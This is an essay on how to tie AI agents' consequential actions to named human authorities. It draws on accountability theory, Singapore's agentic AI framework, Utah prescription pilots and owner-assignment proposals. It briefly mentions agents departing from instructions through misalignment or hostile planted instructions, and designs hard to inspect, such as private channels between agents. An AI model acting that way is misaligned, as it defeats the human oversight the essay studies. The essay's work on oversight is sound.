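# Human authority and accountability for the consequential actions of AI agents

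## What it means for a person to answer for an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes steps in the world to reach a goal that someone gave it. Agents now make payments, change records and run software without a person taking each step. Some of these actions are consequential, meaning that a wrong one would cause harm that is serious or hard to undo. A growing number of proposals would tie every consequential action to a named authority, an identified person, office or body with authority over the action and accountability for it. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a manifesto for software built out of agents, calls for a clear causal chain from human delegation to each action an agent executes. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a designated human owner for every AI identity, accountable in substance and not merely in form. Part of the motive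 is legal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that nobody can assess human negligence until someone has identified the agent and tied its action to the person who sent it. These are all proposals and arguments, and none of them measures whether naming an authority works.

The following example is invented. A city housing office runs an agent that sends tenants reminders, approves rent assistance of up to $2,000, and can stop a household's assistance. One day it wrongly stops a family's payments, having matched the family to a stranger's pay record. Several parties might have to answer:

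- the caseworker, who knows the family but never saw the decision;
- the agent owner, the person whom the office records as accountable for this particular agent;
- the director, who agreed that an agent could stop payments at all;
- the software supplier, which built the agent and sold it to the office;
- the model developer, which made the underlying AI model and has never heard of the family;
- the city's residents, as the body the office serves.

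The residents are on this list, even though they did nothing to the family, because the office acts in their name and with their money. The family are also residents.

### Authority, responsibility, accountability, liability

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and scholars are only slightly more consistent. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability.

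Authority is the recognised right to permit, refuse, limit or stop an action. The director used hers when she gave the agent a standing mandate to stop payments. A standing mandate is advance permission for a whole class of actions within stated limits. Nobody gave an approval, meaning permission for this particular stop before it happened. The caseworker might have spotted the error in a minute, but she had no authority over the agent.

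Cranefield and Oren distinguish two senses of responsibility. The forward-looking sense refers to a task someone has. For example, the agent owner may have had the job of checking how the agent matches records. The backward-looking sense refers to a causal link to a failure, and the cause here may be the supplier's matching code. Neither sense settles whether anyone must give an explanation. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example in which two people meet on a bus because a third passenger left the seat between them empty, and the two later marry. The third passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but no one will call that passenger to account for it.

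Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an action to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Management charts often assign it to the person who has authority over the work. In the widely used RACI matrix (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable, and that person has "yes or no authority" over it. A named authority likewise has both accountability and authority, but this has to be arranged deliberately. Otherwise, the housing office could easily end up with a director who has the authority and a caseworker who has to answer to the family.

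Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Depending on the law, the city might owe the family money even if every employee took care. It might also pay without anyone explaining what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates three legal questions about each act of an agent: for whom the agent acts, whether that legal person has authority to do the act, and who is liable for the loss.

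### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, gives the most useful definition of accountability for this purpose in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor owes an account to, such as a manager, a regulator, a court or a public assembly. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

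Suppose the housing director appears before a city council committee. She tells the councillors which record the agent matched and why the office let it stop payments without further review. They ask how many other households it has confused. They then reach a judgment and may withdraw the agent's mandate or call for her resignation. A press release alone would have provided some explanation but no accountability.

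Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the possibility of consequences, though the forum need not impose any. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. That matters to the family, who probably care more about the rent than about whether anyone is punished. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from work on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur.

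The definition also excludes several things that people often call accountability. The office could publish every log its agent produces and still answer to no one, because transparency does not oblige any forum to scrutinise the logs. Asking tenants beforehand what the agent should be able to do is consultation, which is valuable but involves no justification, judgement or consequences. Control is broader than accountability, since a spending cap or a stop button directs the agent without requiring anyone to explain themselves. Bovens admits that these distinctions are less clear in practice, because officials who expect hard questions change their behaviour in advance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies a similar test to single actions, based on whether people can follow the same delegated action from authorisation through evidence and intervention to remedy, or lose track of it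 among separate logs, policy pages and support queues.

A public body usually answers to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The housing office might face the council, a court, the city auditor, a professional body for social workers and a tenants' association. Each applies its own criteria, so the auditor can accept conduct that a court rejects. Groups such as the tenants' association often have no power to judge or sanction, and Bovens leaves open how far they count as full forums.

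He wrote about people and organisations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes this limitation, which affects how far the model can be applied to AI agents. An agent can produce a record of its steps, or even a fluent justification, but it has no job or savings to lose. For the housing office, the actor has to be a person or an organisation, and it is difficult to decide which one.

### Many hands

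Identifying the actor was hard long before AI agents existed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Committees draft policies, successors inherit them, and people leave before their ideas fail, producing what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

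He describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as one actor, as a court does when the family sues the city. It can summon the person at the top, who takes the blame from outside and deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation's conduct, which is hard to defend except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest approach but takes the most work.

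Thompson also favours personal responsibility, and thinks the hierarchical and collective answers distort the idea. Much of his work is about which excuses to accept. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) replies to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same by pointing out that it would clear every official in turn, leaving no one responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the specific one. Similarly, the housing director could not have predicted which family the AI agent would confuse with a stranger, but she could have predicted that records sometimes get confused.

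Thompson concedes that even after this sorting, the harm an organisation does can exceed anything its members did individually. He proposes appointing overseers in advance who have the independence and knowledge to monitor how the organisation works, and a duty to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, "we will know whom to blame", though he notes the irony that this solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. Proposals to name a person who answers for an AI agent have a similar appeal. But Thompson's overseers answer for the organisation's structure, which they can study and alter, whereas under the proposals someone would often have to answer for each action.

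### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the different worry that there may be no suitable person to answer for some actions of machines. He starts from the principle that people are justly responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This gives a workable rule for ordinary machines. The operator answers for a machine while it behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers when a flaw makes it do something else.

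The rule is hard to apply to machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn there, and no one else had enough control over it either. Matthias argues that blaming any of them would be unjust, which leaves a gap in responsibility. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap.

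*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same argument to today's agents and adds more causes. An agent may depart from its user's instructions because it is misaligned (pursuing something other than what people intended), because a third party has planted hostile instructions, or because it makes a mistake. Users, developers (who build the model or system) and deployers (who put it to use) all lack complete control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people often treat the owner as responsible, but that agents can produce outcomes for which no single human can reasonably claim responsibility.

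One of Matthias's footnotes contains a way to narrow the gap. A manufacturer who sold learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers might be responsible for selling them. Selling them is a separate act from stranding the executive, and a human controlled it. The same is true of the director's decision to let an agent stop payments with no check. A named authority can often fairly answer for such a decision, even when nobody could have foreseen the particular error.

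It also helps to ask what exactly is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability.** Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so no one is fairly to blame.
- **Moral accountability.** People cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when the caseworker cannot tell the family why the money stopped.
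- **Public accountability.** Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- **Active responsibility.** Before any harm occurs, the people who build or use the system do not see their duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Their discussion of public accountability closely fits the housing office. When decisions move into software, discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private firms. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of some US states that used automated systems to allocate welfare benefits, where contractors could not or would not disclose why the systems had failed. They also insist that the culpability gap did not begin with AI, because bureaucracies produce it without AI.

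Naming an agent owner should help most with active responsibility, because that person then knows beforehand that the duty is theirs. It will not by itself make the supplier's software open to inspection, and it cannot make someone who had no control culpable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

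Other philosophers doubt that AI leaves no one responsible for the harm it causes. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. We do not blame the driver, but he owes the parents an answer, and we would be appalled if he said it had nothing to do with him. By this standard, the engineers, testers and users of an AI system may all be answerable for a harm it causes.

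Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases and says the argument is not conclusive. Some philosophers deny that a faultless driver is answerable. Even if Kiener is right, the faultless person owes only an explanation, an acknowledgement and perhaps an apology. A person who shows due care can still avoid blame, so it may be unfair to impose Bovens's last element, the possible consequences, on any individual. I think this leaves the gap smaller than Matthias feared but does not close it.

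An abundance of responsible people is also a practical problem, because a forum cannot pursue everyone who contributed, and picking out a few looks arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can ease this by taking responsibility, because someone who declares themselves answerable gives others permission to hold them to it. An agent owner who knowingly accepts the role might do this. Their acceptance means less if they have no real control or are a front for somebody else. Some evidence suggests that named people may lack such control, and the possibility of fronts is why *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* warns that a definite legal person is not always the responsible one. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves within a formal model that, for some groups of humans and highly autonomous agents, no way of assigning accountability to individuals can meet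 four basic conditions together.

### Four levels

Authority over an agent's actions, and accountability for them, can sit at four levels:

- **Individual:** a particular person, such as the caseworker, the agent owner or the director.
- **Organisation:** the housing office as a body, including the senior officers who answer for it.
- **Several organisations:** the office, the supplier and the model developer, where an action depends on all of them.
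- **Community:** the city's residents, who may act as a forum or may hold authority themselves, for instance by deciding whether any agent should be able to stop a household's assistance.

In a 2025 article for business leaders, Walther uses a different division, with individual, organisational, governmental and global levels, and likewise says that they must work together.

Several levels can be answerable for the same action. Thompson shows that a forum that pursues only individuals punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, or lets them "take responsibility" without consequence, while a forum that pursues only the organisation blames or excuses all its members equally, whatever each of them did. Kiener, drawing on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. So when the city compensates the family, the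 director still owes the council an explanation, and the agent owner still has to find out why the agent mistook a stranger's pay record for theirs.

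## Deciding which actions need a named person

The housing office's agent takes thousands of actions a month, most of them sending reminders. Nobody suggests that the director should answer to a council committee for each reminder, so someone has to decide which actions are consequential. That decision determines what the named people will look at and what they will never see. Advice on how to make it comes mainly from official guidance and from companies describing their own practice, with very little measurement of results.

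### Singapore's criteria

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has one of the more detailed sets of criteria. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework is non-binding guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on the field of work and how much error it tolerates, so an agent that moves money can do more damage than one that summarises internal meetings. It also depends on which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, and on whether it can change records or only read them. Finally, it depends on whether a change can be reversed, which may be difficult if the change triggers further obligations, as a contract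 or a sale does.

Something is more likely to go wrong when an agent has more autonomy, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a fixed procedure. The likelihood also rises with the complexity of the task and the surrounding system, especially where several agents hand work to one another. Access matters too, because an agent that reads the open web may encounter hostile instructions. An agent from an outside supplier adds further risk because the organisation sees and controls less of it.

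These criteria grade a whole use of an agent. The housing agent would come out badly on nearly all of them, but that does not settle which of its actions need a person. For this IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
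- atypical actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- user-defined actions, which the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, the trigger for irreversible actions would cover every reminder the housing agent sends, because nobody can unsend a message. IMDA offers its triggers as examples, not rules, and it would be more useful to ask whether anyone can undo the harm than whether anyone can undo the action. An apology is usually enough to make up for a wrong reminder. The office can restart a wrongly stopped payment in a moment, but the family may have lost the flat by then. The trigger for atypical actions would not have helped the family either, because the agent had found a matching pay record and only the stakes distinguished this stop from any other.

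### The Dayos tickets

IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored every type of ticket at its own IT helpdesk before its agent went live there. The scores covered three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Dayos then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
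|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent, with the user confirming; a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly |
| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections | An engineer, who signs off the agent's diagnosis and proposed fix |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | People only; the agent does not touch these |

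Dayos sorted types of ticket, which takes little work because it is done only once. The drawback is that an unusual ticket is treated as harmless if its type is considered harmless. For example, Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset can't undo the impostor's access to whatever they read in the meantime.

The question about human review also differs from the other two because it concerns how hard the agent's work is to check, not the harm it could do. If a type of ticket is both dangerous and hard to review, a firm could treat the difficulty as a reason to keep the agent away from it or to stop reviewing it. Dayos has so far kept the agent away from the dangerous tickets, and says it may reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. The company retired its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a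 year in licence costs, but IMDA's account gives no error rate for any tier. The case therefore shows that a firm can run such a scheme, but not whether Dayos assigned tickets to the right tiers.

### Approval and standing mandate

The engineer who signs off a fix is giving an approval, while the automated tickets run under a standing mandate. An approver sees the facts of the particular action and can fairly answer for allowing it. Someone who grants a mandate sees only a class of actions and some limits, so they can fairly answer for granting it on those terms and for monitoring what follows.

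Well-chosen limits can tightly restrict what a mandate allows. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose case IMDA also reports, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates and expense caps apply, and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, yet here one person authorises a whole month of them in advance. This seems reasonable because the director knows roughly what the total should be.

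People can also grant a mandate without quite noticing. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, needs an engineer's permission to edit files, and that permission lasts for the session. Permission to run a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer) lasts permanently for that project or command. An engineer who seems to be approving one action is therefore permitting a class of them. Tencent partly corrects for this by requiring new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles a permitted one.

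The main argument for mandates is that they save reviewers' time. Suppose the housing agent takes 20,000 actions a month (both the office and this figure are invented). If a person spent one minute approving each action, the work would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs, and a minute is barely enough to compare two pay records. If the office required approval for only 400 consequential actions and allowed six minutes for each, the work would take 40 hours, about an eighth as long. The reviewer would have six times as long for each consequential action, but might not use that time well.

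That leaves 19,600 actions that nobody checks beforehand, so the office can find errors in them only afterwards. Checking a random 2% at six minutes each would take another 39 hours. This sample is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If a fault affects 100 actions a month, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to about 18% if the fault affects only ten.

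Approval also needs a rule for when the approver is away. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default. This works well when the action would stop a household's assistance, because the family keeps its money, but it works badly for an emergency grant, where doing nothing may cause harm.

### A mandate that widens in stages

An organisation can start by having a person approve each action and later move to review after the fact. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, a physician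 checks a sample every week.

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, reports that two physicians approve each of the early prescriptions and that the final sample is 10% a month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

The system serves only adults, does not cover severe acne, and can choose only among preapproved topical treatments. Its mandate widens in stages. The company says the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and that moving on requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The requirement for state approval is probably the most useful part of the design for others to copy, because it prevents the company from advancing the system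 on its own.

The numerical conditions are weaker than they sound. If one patient in 100 had a serious adverse event on average, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100. If the company counts agreement by prescription, it could meet a 95% standard even if 25 out of 500 prescriptions that patients had already received were disputed. This may be an acceptable way to learn when the prescriptions are for acne creams.

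Utah's earlier pilot with a company called Doctronic is harder to defend on the same terms. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression, and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If spread evenly, the first 250 patients would amount to little more than one per drug. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, complained to the state in May that designs of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Review is episodic under any standing mandate, but the objection becomes strong when the approval stage is too short to have tested what the mandate then covers.

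A mandate can also specify when the AI must hand over to a person. In another Utah pilot, with the company Legion, the AI may renew prescriptions but may not change a dose or prescribe controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects pregnancy, suicidality or severe adverse effects, or if the patient asks.

After Nolla's first stage, no physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it, so it matters who is accountable instead. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and forbids it to disclaim liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. There is some doubt about whether the state could grant the whole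 mandate. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Nolla's system can presumably write a prescription as well on its first day as on its hundredth, but its permission changes from stage to stage. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 proposal by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, is based on this distinction. It rates what an agent can do on a scale from C1 to C5 and separately assigns the agent an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5.

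| Level | The human's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carries out the task | Run one limited task when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decides and acts | Give advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Act, if a human approves the step, or can reverse it, or has a way to limit the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Carry out open-ended work, including irreversible steps, without approval of each |
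| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Make and carry out decisions within that policy |

An agent's capability limits the level it can be given, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. Within that limit, reviewers consider possible impact, reversibility and safeguards, and choose a level whose risk they find acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues tie the allowed level to how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume, and they expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

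They describe two systems in use at the company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that depends on the repaired data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3, but the company limits it to giving advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

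The separation is helpful because capabilities keep improving, and each better model could otherwise be used to argue for less supervision. Someone has to decide to extend the mandate, and that person can be named. The proposal is less helpful for identifying which actions are consequential, because it assigns one level to a whole system. The housing agent needs something like A4 for sending reminders and A2 for stopping a family's payments. An office could fix this by assigning levels to types of action, as Dayos did. Zheng and colleagues say their two cases demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they do not compare failures with and without it.

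Setting the level by what an organisation is willing to answer for also has a problem. In Bovens's sense of accountability, the organisation owes its account to a forum, which may disagree about how much risk the organisation should take on. A reckless organisation may be willing to answer for far more than it could put right.

### Small actions that add up

All of these schemes judge an action, a type of action or a system, but serious harm can build up from actions that pass every test. If the housing agent wrongly approves 300 grants of $1,500, the city loses $450,000 even though no grant exceeds the agent's $2,000 limit. This is more likely with software than with human staff, because one faulty matching rule repeats the same mistake wherever two tenants have similar names, while twenty caseworkers make different mistakes. IMDA describes a related problem in which an agent invents an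 inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

A trigger for atypical actions gives little protection because it compares each action with the usual ones. If the agent slowly becomes harsher with everyone, the median action becomes harsher too, so the agent's actions still count as typical.

Limits on totals work better. Terminal 3's ceiling applies to the whole payroll transfer, not to each salary. The housing office could likewise cap how many households' assistance the agent stops in a week, and treat exceeding the cap as a consequential action that needs its own approval. A cap still won't reveal a pattern such as refusing applicants from one district more often than others. To find that, the office has to assign someone to review a month of decisions together.

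### Harm that appears later

An action is reversible in practice only if someone discovers the error before the chance to undo it has passed. Zheng and colleagues call the repairs to drilling data reversible, but also warn that a bad repair job can cause "silent data-quality regressions". An engineer cannot reverse a silent error until someone finds it, and by then other systems may have used the data. Dayos has the same problem with its automated tickets, where a mistake that the user does not notice can stand until an audit happens to include it. In Utah, stages of four and eight weeks may be long enough for a rash to appear but too short for anyone to discover a missed diagnosis.

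The delay can also hide which action was consequential. Suppose the housing agent merges a tenant's file with a stranger's pay record during a routine clean-up in March, and the mistake has no effect until the agent recalculates everyone's assistance in November. The office sensibly requires human approval to stop payments, so a caseworker reviews the case. The merged file shows an income above the limit, and she approves the stop. The damaging action was the merge eight months earlier, a small edit that nobody had thought worth reviewing.

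An office can give itself time to correct an error before acting. If it told the family two weeks before stopping the money, and showed them the pay record it was relying on, the people best able to spot the error would see it while it was still easy to correct.

### Who sets the threshold

In nearly every case so far, the organisation that runs the agent also decides which of its actions are consequential. Dayos scored its own tickets. ExxonMobil uses its own questionnaire and decision process to judge whether a risk is acceptable. IMDA lets organisations judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, without specifying who must find it tolerable. These organisations save money when fewer actions need a person. At six minutes each, moving 1,600 more actions into the consequential class would take the housing office 160 extra hours a month, or roughly one salary, and a manager with a tight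 budget can find reasons to class those actions as routine.

Self-interest gives an organisation good reason to set careful thresholds for errors that would harm the organisation itself. ExxonMobil would suffer if its agent corrupted drilling data, and it runs both of its systems below the level they are capable of. Dayos likewise bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes. An organisation has much less reason to be careful when the errors harm other people. Utah's ban on disclaimers is meant to address this through liability, which can shift some of the cost back to the organisation, but only if the injured person discovers the harm and pursues it.

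Utah went further and gave an outside body a say, but the company still had a large part in setting the terms. Nolla proposed the safety protocol in the agreement. The state receives monthly reports on patients and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but the company writes them. Nolla had said before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so the 95% condition is slightly below the rate it had already reported. That threshold is defensible as a way to catch deterioration, but it is not hard to meet.

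Who else should take part is disputed. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. News From The States quotes the board's charge that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that neither it nor the state had any motive beyond finding the best policy for the public. The state consulted more widely the next time. KSL reports that members of the licensing board helped develop the acne pilot, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators for its October pilots.

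The housing office has no such partner. It is a poor judge of which actions need a named person, because it saves time when it calls an action routine, and its tenants bear most of the harm when that decision is wrong.

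## Which individual should be named

Suppose the housing office now requires a named person whenever its agent stops a family's payments. It still has to choose whom to name. In this version, a benefits manager told the agent to recheck every household's income. The agent matched the family to a stranger's pay record, and a caseworker approved stopping the payments. The agent also has an owner, and two years earlier the director accepted the risk that remained after testing and approved the agent's use.

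| Person | What they know | What they can stop | What they can fairly be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who gave the instruction (benefits manager) | What they asked for and why, but rarely how the agent did it | Their own request, while it is running | A careless or improper instruction |
| Approver (caseworker) | The facts of this case, as far as the agent presents them | This one action, before it happens | Approving despite an error they could see |
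| Agent owner | How the agent usually behaves and what has gone wrong before | The whole agent, if they have the permissions | Ignoring warnings or leaving bad limits in place |
| Person who accepted the remaining risk (director) | The test results and known weaknesses at launch | The launch, and usually the service afterwards | Launching without adequate checks |

The benefits manager is easy to identify, but her request was reasonable and she could not have known the agent would confuse two people. Other actions have no obvious user. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running, on a schedule or in response to a trigger, so the "user" may be someone who typed a sentence a year ago.

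The caseworker knows most about this particular family. However, an approver can be named only where someone approves the AI's actions, which is far from universal. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports a poll of more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity. Only 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organisation.

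An agent owner sees many cases, so they might notice that the agent confused three other families last month. The job may need two people. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, recommends recording both a business owner and a technical owner. This makes sense for the housing office, where the person who understands rent assistance may be unable to change a matching rule. The office would still have to settle in advance which owner decides if they disagree about switching the agent off.

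Of the four, only the director chose whether an agent should be able to stop payments. Her knowledge is also the oldest, and organisations do not always keep a clear record of such decisions. US federal information systems need a security approval called an authority to operate. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies answered the question about this approval for only 46% of the 2025 entries that required an answer. Even a "yes" may refer to a larger system, so it does not show that anyone reviewed the AI itself.

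The office does not have to pick one of these people to answer for everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owner or approval authority, so that it does not depend on finding a single decisive person afterwards. The agent owner is the best first contact for the family and the council, because every action has an owner even if nobody requested or approved it. The owner would have to find out what happened, and the other three would each answer for their own decision.

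### What four proposals would require

The four proposals below differ in what the named person would answer for, and none includes a trial in a working organisation.

The broadest proposal is the *API Liability Framework*, published on a website that names no author. An API call is a request from one program to another, and agents commonly use such calls to make payments or change records. The framework would make every automated action legally attributable to one person. That person need not approve actions in advance, but an audit trail must lead to them. They could be a developer, an operator or an executive, depending on the case. Personal liability is meant to discourage designs that are hard to inspect, such as private channels between agents.

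This leaves open which individual to name, since the allocation "can vary by context". An organisation that is free to choose might choose someone junior. Personal liability is also a poor way to fund compensation. Few employees could repay the $450,000 that the housing agent's 300 wrong grants would cost the city. Liability might still motivate someone who can redesign or stop the agent to prevent errors, but it would do little if the liable person can do neither.

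*Who Governs the Machine?*, by Andrew Kurtz and Klaudia Krawiecka, sets out a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy that requires every AI identity to have a designated human accountability owner. Before an agent goes live, the organisation documents the business reason for it, names the owner, specifies the minimum access the agent needs, reviews its security and enters it in a registry. The owner then periodically confirms that the agent's access is still appropriate. After an incident, investigators identify the agent, reconstruct what it did and assign accountability to the appropriate owner and level of the organisation.

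Kurtz and Krawiecka set a target of naming owners for more than 90% of active AI identities in the first six months. They acknowledge that no study has tested their roadmap by following organisations over time. Scale could be a serious problem, because they want an owner for service accounts and access tokens as well as agents, and they report that such machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. If one employee in ten served as an owner, each would have over 800 identities. Most would need little attention, but the owner may not notice when one starts confusing tenants.

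A "responsibility anchor" has a narrower task. Wang and Liu, computer scientists at the Harbin Institute of Technology, define it in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) as a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk of a software change. In their scheme, agents may write and test a change but cannot accept its risk. A person who can install a change does not necessarily have the right to accept its risk either. For example, a repository administrator may have the necessary password but no authority over the business consequences.

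Wang and Liu express the condition for accepting a change *x* as a logical formula:

Accepted(*x*) = Eligible(*x*) ∧ Accept*ₖ*(*x*) for every required anchor *k*

A change is eligible if it passes the engineering checks and every part of the business it affects has a valid anchor. In the paper's example, an ordering system begins to distinguish orders that customers cancelled from orders that expired unpaid. If different people govern orders and payments, both must accept the change. If only the person who governs orders has accepted, the change waits. If nobody validly holds the payments role, the change is not eligible, and adding reviewers does not make it eligible.

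It is useful well beyond software to distinguish a person who has not yet agreed from a role that nobody holds. A busy organisation can easily mistake a vacant role for a delayed approval and wait for a signature that nobody has the right to give. Wang and Liu's proposal would help the housing office decide who can change the matching rule or widen the agent's mandate, but it would not identify who answers for each stopped payment. They present it as theory that still needs controlled, longitudinal and field studies.

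In *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* (2025), Frimpong, of SBS Swiss Business School, proposes an Ultimate AI Accountability Owner, one person or role with final accountability for an AI system's outcomes, from its design to legal liability for harm. An existing executive would normally take on the role. At a trading firm, for example, the chief investment officer would approve a risk assessment for each algorithm, have the power to halt it while it was trading, and report to a board committee.

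Frimpong uses published material to apply the idea in retrospect to Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices and IBM's Watson for Oncology. Nobody in these cases held the role, so they illustrate the proposal without testing it. The flash crash is an awkward example because, as Frimpong says, no single algorithm was to blame. An accountability owner at every trading firm might have truthfully reported that their own algorithm worked as intended. In the Watson case, the chief medical officer would review and approve all AI-generated treatment plans, but one executive at a busy hospital could hardly review them all carefully.

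Frimpong proposes two tests: a survey asking executives at about a hundred firms whether they would accept the role, and a year-long study at a hospital. The survey is a good idea because Frimpong concedes that fear of liability may deter qualified people. Giving the role to technical staff with no decision-making power would avoid the executives' reluctance but make the role ineffective.

### A person or an office

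The *API Liability Framework* requires the named party to be an individual human, while Wang and Liu and Frimpong also allow a role. A person can explain what they knew and why they acted, and may take more care because their name is on the record. A role continues through holidays and resignations, so the family can still write to "the agent owner" after three people have held the job. But a role has no memory or conscience, and a forum that questions only its current holder may be questioning someone who did not hold it at the time.

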